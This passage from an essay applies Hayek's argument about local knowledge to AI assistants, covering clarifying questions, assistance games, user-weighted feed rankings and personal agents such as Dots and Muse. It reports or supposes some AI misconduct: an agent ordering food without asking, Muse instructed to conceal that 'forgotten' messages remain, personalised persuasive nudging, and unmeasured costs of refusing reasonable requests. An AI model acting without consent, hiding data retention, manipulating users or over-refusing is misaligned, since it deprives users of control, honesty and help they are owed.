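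The researchers then consider two topics, each of which only one group knows at first hand. Each topic has a local aggregator that learns only from the group that knows the topic, and that group also relies on the aggregator more than the other group does. People's beliefs about both topics are then more accurate than they would be without an aggregator. If a single global aggregator replaces the local ones, people learn less about at least one topic.

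This supports specialised training more than separate ownership, since one company could run both local aggregators. The global aggregator has to give each group the same weight on both topics, whereas a real language model could learn to give more weight to nurses on hospitals and to farmers on soil. The local aggregators do better because each learns from the right people, and the theoretical model assumes that those people have already been identified.

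The result about speed complicates the usual practice of updating a model more often to keep up with changing preferences. A recommender that retrains every hour learns sooner that people want sun cream, but it also learns sooner from clicks that its own last recommendations produced.

### Which arguments apply to preferences

Mises's argument about capital goods does not apply here, because a chatbot that suggests a dinner doesn't have to choose between a coal mine and a hydroelectric plant. The company behind it does have to decide how much to spend on computers and annotators, but it operates in a market and can look up their prices. Most of what entrepreneurs discover about cheaper production is also irrelevant to what one person wants. Their inventions are more relevant, because past comparisons between answers cannot show how people would react to a kind of answer that nobody has offered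 them.

Hayek's argument about unrecorded circumstances applies almost unchanged to centrally learned models of preferences. Walmart can replace a shop manager's judgment about soap because thousands of sales show how much soap people buy, but there is no such record for one person's dinner on a particular evening. If a woman's oven broke this morning, headquarters could not learn that from more computing power or from data on her usual habits.

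The claim that exchange creates data applies in a weaker form. For Boettke and colleagues, the important data are prices and profits, which require buyers, sellers and competition. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar dishes may also create information that did not exist before, even without a market. A company could elicit the same information by offering her both dishes. It would then be learning centrally, but only after she had chosen. Without a price, it would also learn little about how much the meal was worth to her.

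Acemoglu and colleagues' feedback loop also applies to tastes, but it is harder to evaluate for tastes than for facts. In their model, an error is the distance between what people believe and the average of their original estimates. There is no such benchmark for someone who has come to enjoy a kind of music because a feed kept playing it. The model also cannot represent people who keep wanting different things, because everyone in it ends up with the same belief.

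Acemoglu's example of Stalin is about power, not missing knowledge. The same concern applies to any company that could profit by using what it knows against its users, and better data would only make it easier to do so.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula favours letting the centre decide only if λ > 1 + 3α. A single dinner can never meet this condition, because there is no second café to coordinate with and so λ is 1. Any case for central control would have to rest on something else, such as a stronger incentive for the company to improve its model. But the company can also tell the woman what it knows about recipes and leave the choice of dinner to her, just as Goldfarb says headquarters can share its knowledge with franchisees.

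## Deciding with the person's participation

Hayek thought society could benefit from a person's local knowledge only by leaving the decision to that person or by making it with their "active coöperation". A chatbot that gives information about recipes and leaves the choice of dinner to the user is close to the first arrangement. Most AI assistants seem to work in the second way, because a company trains one model for everybody and users add the facts of their own case when they ask for something.

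Training gives the model language, thousands of recipes, general norms such as warning people about common allergies, and a good idea of the range of dinners people like. The woman tells it that her oven is broken, and it suggests a stovetop dish she may never have heard of. Hayek had described these two flows of information as alternatives, where either one authority gets all the knowledge or individuals get the further information they need to fit their plans to everyone else's.

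An assistant can have local information and still not meet Hayek's condition. Suppose it reads the woman's email, finds a message from a repairman about the oven, and orders a takeaway without asking her. It has acted on her circumstances, but she took no part in the decision. In 1945 a planner could hardly have learned such a fact without her help, so Hayek had little reason to separate using her knowledge from involving her in the decision. An assistant can also involve her without knowing her circumstances, as when it asks her to approve a baked pasta but knows nothing about her kitchen.

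### What a question is worth

In the college-aid example, the best single answer for all students mentions the grant and achieves an average utility of 0.92. An assistant that first asked students whether they needed financial help could give each of them the answer they preferred, raising the average to 1. Asking is therefore better if having to answer the question lowers each student's utility by less than 0.08.

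In general, a question that reveals the hidden context *z* is worth

(average over *z* of the best *u(a, z)*) − (best average *u(a, z)* for any single *a*)

The value of the question can't be negative, because the assistant could always ignore the reply. But if asking takes 0.05 from everyone, not everyone benefits. The 80% who don't need the grant go from 0.9 to 0.95, while the low-income students, who would have heard about the grant anyway, drop from 1 to 0.95. If the company would otherwise have followed the votes and left the grant out, the average without the question would have been 0.80. Asking would then add 0.20, before the 0.05 is subtracted, and the whole gain would go to the low-income students.

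The company can't work out these values from its comparisons. Students who wanted the information only slightly could have cast the same votes, and a question would then be worth at most 0.02.

The value of asking also depends on people answering truthfully. If a tenth of the low-income students were too embarrassed to say they needed help, the average after asking would be 0.98, and the question would be worth 0.06. If 40% were too embarrassed, the question would be worth nothing, and the company would do just as well by mentioning the grant to everyone.

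An assistant that already knows something about a student can ask less often. Let *p* be the probability that this student needs the grant. Mentioning it is worth 0.9 + 0.1*p* on average and leaving it out is worth 1 − *p*, so asking adds the smaller of 0.1(1 − *p*) and *p*. This gain is about 0.01 when *p* is 1% or 90%. It is highest at about 9%, well below 50%, because wrongly leaving out the grant does ten times as much harm as wrongly including it. If asking a question itself reduces the value by 0.05, the assistant should ask only students whose probability is between 5% and 50%.

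Clarifying questions may take less of a user's time than they seem to, because they can prevent several rounds of correction. In 2025, Shirley Wu and colleagues trained a chatbot called CollabLLM by simulating how a conversation would continue and rewarding replies that eventually led to a good result, as clarifying questions often do. In a study with 201 people, the training increased users' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. But on common tests, chatbots lose points for asking what an unclear request means, because those tests score one reply at a time.

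Knowing what to ask is partly general knowledge, which a central model is well placed to supply. Few people who want advice on health or money will think to mention everything that affects their safety. A good assistant could ask about debts, illnesses and family support one at a time, as an experienced adviser would, so the user would only need to know the answers.

The philosopher Travis LaCroix goes further in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024), arguing that linguistic communication is necessary for robust value alignment. Misalignment often arises because one party knows something the other doesn't, and language allows people to describe a goal as precisely as they need to. Someone who wants "something quick, but not what we had on Tuesday" can't convey that with a click. LaCroix also points out that parents have always raised children whose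 values might differ from their own, and have relied heavily on language to pass their own values on.

This supports LaCroix's weaker claim that language is very valuable for alignment. It is harder to show that language is necessary, because the support assistant learned from saved chats what good agents couldn't explain. The woman can't describe how much novelty her children will tolerate either. For that kind of knowledge, showing her three dishes and watching which one she picks probably works better than asking for a description.

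### Machines that are unsure of the goal

An assistant also needs a reason to ask. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed a design now known as an assistance game. It has two players, a person and a machine, both rewarded according to the person's utility, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each of a range of goals the person might have, and treats whatever the person does as evidence about them, including correcting the machine or trying to switch it off.

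Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to order the woman a takeaway. There is a 70% chance that she would be glad, which makes the order worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that she has already started cooking, which makes it worth −20. Ordering without asking is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first is worth 7, because she will refuse whenever the order would be a mistake. Even if she gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time, asking would be worth 3.75.

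A machine that was certain she wanted the takeaway would have no reason to ask. The design therefore works only if the machine is uncertain when it should be, and standard preference models are poor at this. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, these models can still score the answers almost as far apart as when people agree. An assistant that relied on such a model would often act when it should have asked. Models that predict a distribution of scores for each answer would be a better basis for deciding when to ask.

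The range of possible goals is also set centrally. If it doesn't allow for a broken oven, the machine will treat each pasta bake the woman rejects as evidence that she dislikes pasta, and will become more confident of this with every rejection.

Until recently, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant called AssistanceZero to help people put up buildings in the video game Minecraft. The assistant had to infer from the player's moves which of more than 10^400 possible buildings the player wanted. In a test with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

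This is good evidence that a machine can be useful while still learning the goal. The game is a favourable case, however, because the player has a definite building in mind and can immediately see when the assistant misplaces a block. Someone choosing between two unfamiliar dishes doesn't yet have a goal for a machine to infer.

### Letting users set the ranking

Asking about every post would make a feed unusable, so a platform might let users change what the ranking optimizes for. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, by Farnaz Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, tests such a system on X. A central language model, GPT-4o, scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of 19 values, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. If someone sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post that scores 2 for tradition and 4 for security gets 2 + 1 =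 3 points.

GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human judgment by 0.95 points, and a single human annotator's scores differed by 1.07. So for this task, a central model can supply the general knowledge of what a post expresses. The experiments tested whether people could recognise the results of their own settings.

In the first, 141 American users filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from posts X had selected for them, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly, and were asked which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 100% for dominance, which only four people judged, to 47.1%, no better than guessing, for not upsetting other people.

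In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They correctly identified the resulting feed 63.4% of the time. Those who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had changed more. Guessing would be right half the time, so if people guessed whenever they didn't recognise the feed, they recognised it in about 45% of trials after changing one slider and about 23% after changing more.

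The controls work, but their effects soon become hard for people to follow. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found no significant difference in reported effort when people had more sliders. Some people with all 19 sliders complained of too many options, while others were frustrated that they could change only a few. The study didn't test whether people were happier with their feeds after using the sliders for a while.

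Sliders express lasting values better than passing circumstances, since few people would reset 19 sliders because they have an exam tomorrow. Users also can't use them to ask for caring and security together only when a post is political, which is one reason the researchers suggest letting users describe what they want in words. Hayek's complaint about lumping different things together also applies, since the designers chose the 19 categories. The sliders could only reorder the posts that X's engagement algorithm had already selected, about 200 at a time.

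### Assistants with access to people's accounts

Personal agents overcome some of these limits because they can look things up instead of waiting for the user to mention them. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reports that they can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects.

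OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price fell by $300 within weeks of the user buying it. The agent notices the new price, checks whether the shop refunds the difference, and starts a claim once the user approves. Hayek admired the trader who lived on knowledge of such temporary price differences. Here the agent has that knowledge, and the user may have forgotten what the television cost. But the user might know something that isn't in any account, such as a plan to return the television tomorrow, and the request for approval gives them a chance to use it.

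Muse relies more on memory. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), it updates its files on each user every hour and reviews the day's conversations every night. It is instructed to infer goals that users "have not said out loud". This can save a lot of questions, as in the college example, where an assistant that was fairly sure about a student had little to gain by asking. But wrong guesses can go unnoticed, because users can't correct a guess they have never seen. Even long interviews did not help simulations predict what people would do with real money, so an agent that spends its user's money may need to ask even when it has a detailed file.

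Reported tests of these agents don't settle the matter. Forlini writes that OpenAI measures Dots on tasks such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from mailing lists. Checking that groceries arrived is much easier than checking that they were the ones the user would have wanted that evening.

Users can decide how often these systems ask for permission. They choose which apps to connect and what a Dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Since June 2026, OpenAI has also let ChatGPT users choose whether connected apps ask always, before making any change, or only before important changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* list asking only before important changes as the default in workplaces. Under that default, ChatGPT reads from connected apps automatically but asks before actions that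 could have serious effects elsewhere, reveal sensitive information or be hard to undo.

The rules for purchases are stricter for now. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase by an agent requires a security check. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects people to delegate more over time.

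The value-of-asking calculation suggests that they will want to. Suppose an agent picks the wrong item 2% of the time, a wrong item is a complete loss, and the user always spots the mistake. A check then saves an average of 20 cents on a $10 purchase and $10 on a $500 purchase. If avoiding the interruption is worth 50 cents to the user, checks are worthwhile only for purchases above $25. The calculation leaves out the protection that identity checks give against theft. But people who approve dozens of small purchases a week may stop reading the details, and then miss the expensive mistake as well.

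### Who frames the choice

Approving a purchase is a narrow kind of participation, because the agent has already decided what to propose. The philosopher Philipp Koralus thinks this could gradually deprive people of control over their lives. His paper *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes a dilemma in which people who refuse help will be overwhelmed by the number of choices they face, but people who accept it will let someone else's framing determine where they end up, in a kind of "autocomplete for life".

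Koralus starts from research on nudges, which change what people do without removing any options. An employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or make everyone choose. Only the third has no default, and even then the wording may influence people. Choosing also takes time, and people have far too little attention to do it for every decision. Addressing complaints about tiring questions therefore tends to worsen the problem of manipulative defaults, and vice versa.

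The framing problem is more serious the more easily people are swayed. Koralus notes that framing effects are harder to find than popular books suggest, that experience weakens some of them, and that one analysis found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for unpublished failures. But most of this research tested the same nudge on everyone, while Muse looks for what works on each person. Its instructions, quoted by TIME, give the example of a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 p.m. The average effects in published studies are weak evidence of how well such personalized nudges would work.

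Koralus would have AI ask open questions, as Socrates did, to help people examine what they want instead of steering them towards an answer. That seems valuable for choosing a career, but few people want a philosophical dialogue about dinner. A single open question, such as whether anything is different tonight, would still prompt the person to mention the broken oven, while a choice between two recipes that both need baking would not.

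Information users supply may also end up at the centre. Meta collects lessons from users' agents to improve the product, such as when Muse's nudges are most persuasive, after the agents have removed names and other identifying details. It told TIME that it doesn't share an agent's data with its advertising system or with other users' agents. If a user tells Muse to forget something, the original message may remain in the chat, and Muse has instructions not to mention this. As of October, Meta was planning but had not yet released an encryption option that would prevent even the company from reading the data.

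It matters for Hayek's argument what kind of lesson passes from a user's agent to the central model. That many people with a broken oven like stovetop curry is general knowledge, and everyone gains if the next version of the model contains it. The fact that this woman's oven is broken can stay with her agent until the oven is fixed. A lesson about persuasion is also general, but it gives the company more influence over choices that users are supposed to make. Users who expect this may tell their agents less, as workers do when they think an employer will use their knowledge against them, and the agents would then lose the local information that made them useful.

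### General rules and particular circumstances

Better information about users doesn't protect other people. A landlord who wants to turn away a tenant because of her religion can supply every relevant fact about the flat, and an assistant that knows more will write him a more convincing excuse. Muse also keeps notes on users' friends and colleagues, including people who have never used it and had no say. If a thousand agents each find the same cheap flat, knowing what their users want doesn't settle who should get it. A price or several rounds of communication might settle it, but an agent that answers to one person has no reason to let someone else have the flat.

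Hayek himself argued for dealing with some of these problems centrally. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he held that the state should make rules for general types of situations and leave individuals free in everything that depends on time and place, since only they can fully know those circumstances. He admitted that it looks paradoxical to prefer a method of control because nobody can foresee its precise results, but he considered this the rationale of the rule of law.

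One rule of this form is that assistants must ask before doing anything irreversible. The company can write it without knowing about anyone's oven, and the user still makes the particular decision. General rules can also do better than learning from votes. In the college example, a rule to mention the grant to every student requires no local information and still serves students better on average than the reward model's choice. The company would have to know that the grant matters enormously to students who qualify, but any college adviser could tell it that.

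Any general rule gives the wrong result in some cases. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Hayek argued that people should keep to the rules that experience has shown to work best overall, even though they don't know what will follow in the particular case. He cited Abba Lerner, an opponent in the calculation debate, who had written that someone who knew all the circumstances would sometimes do better to set a generally beneficial rule aside. An assistant can partly avoid this problem because users can explain, when they ask for help, why their case is an exception. But the assistant usually can't check the explanation. If a false explanation would mainly hurt the person who gives it, as when someone claims to have no allergies, it makes sense to believe them. Rules that protect other people have to be firmer, because someone who wants to poison somebody can easily claim to be a toxicologist.

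Hayek's argument is less useful for deciding who should write these rules. He had in mind laws that everyone could know in advance, whereas a company can change its assistant's rules whenever it likes and may prefer rules that suit its business. Unlike users, the tenant whom the landlord rejected can't switch to a competitor.

He also warned against adding restrictions one at a time. Econlib's *F.A. Hayek* quotes his view that people who decide each issue on its own merits always overestimate the advantages of central direction, because they rarely know what a restriction has prevented. AI companies are in the same position, because a harmful answer produces complaints and headlines, while a user whose reasonable request is refused may just close the window. A company could have specialists review a random sample of refusals to estimate how much useful help its rules prevent, although the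 specialists would again be judging for people they don't know.
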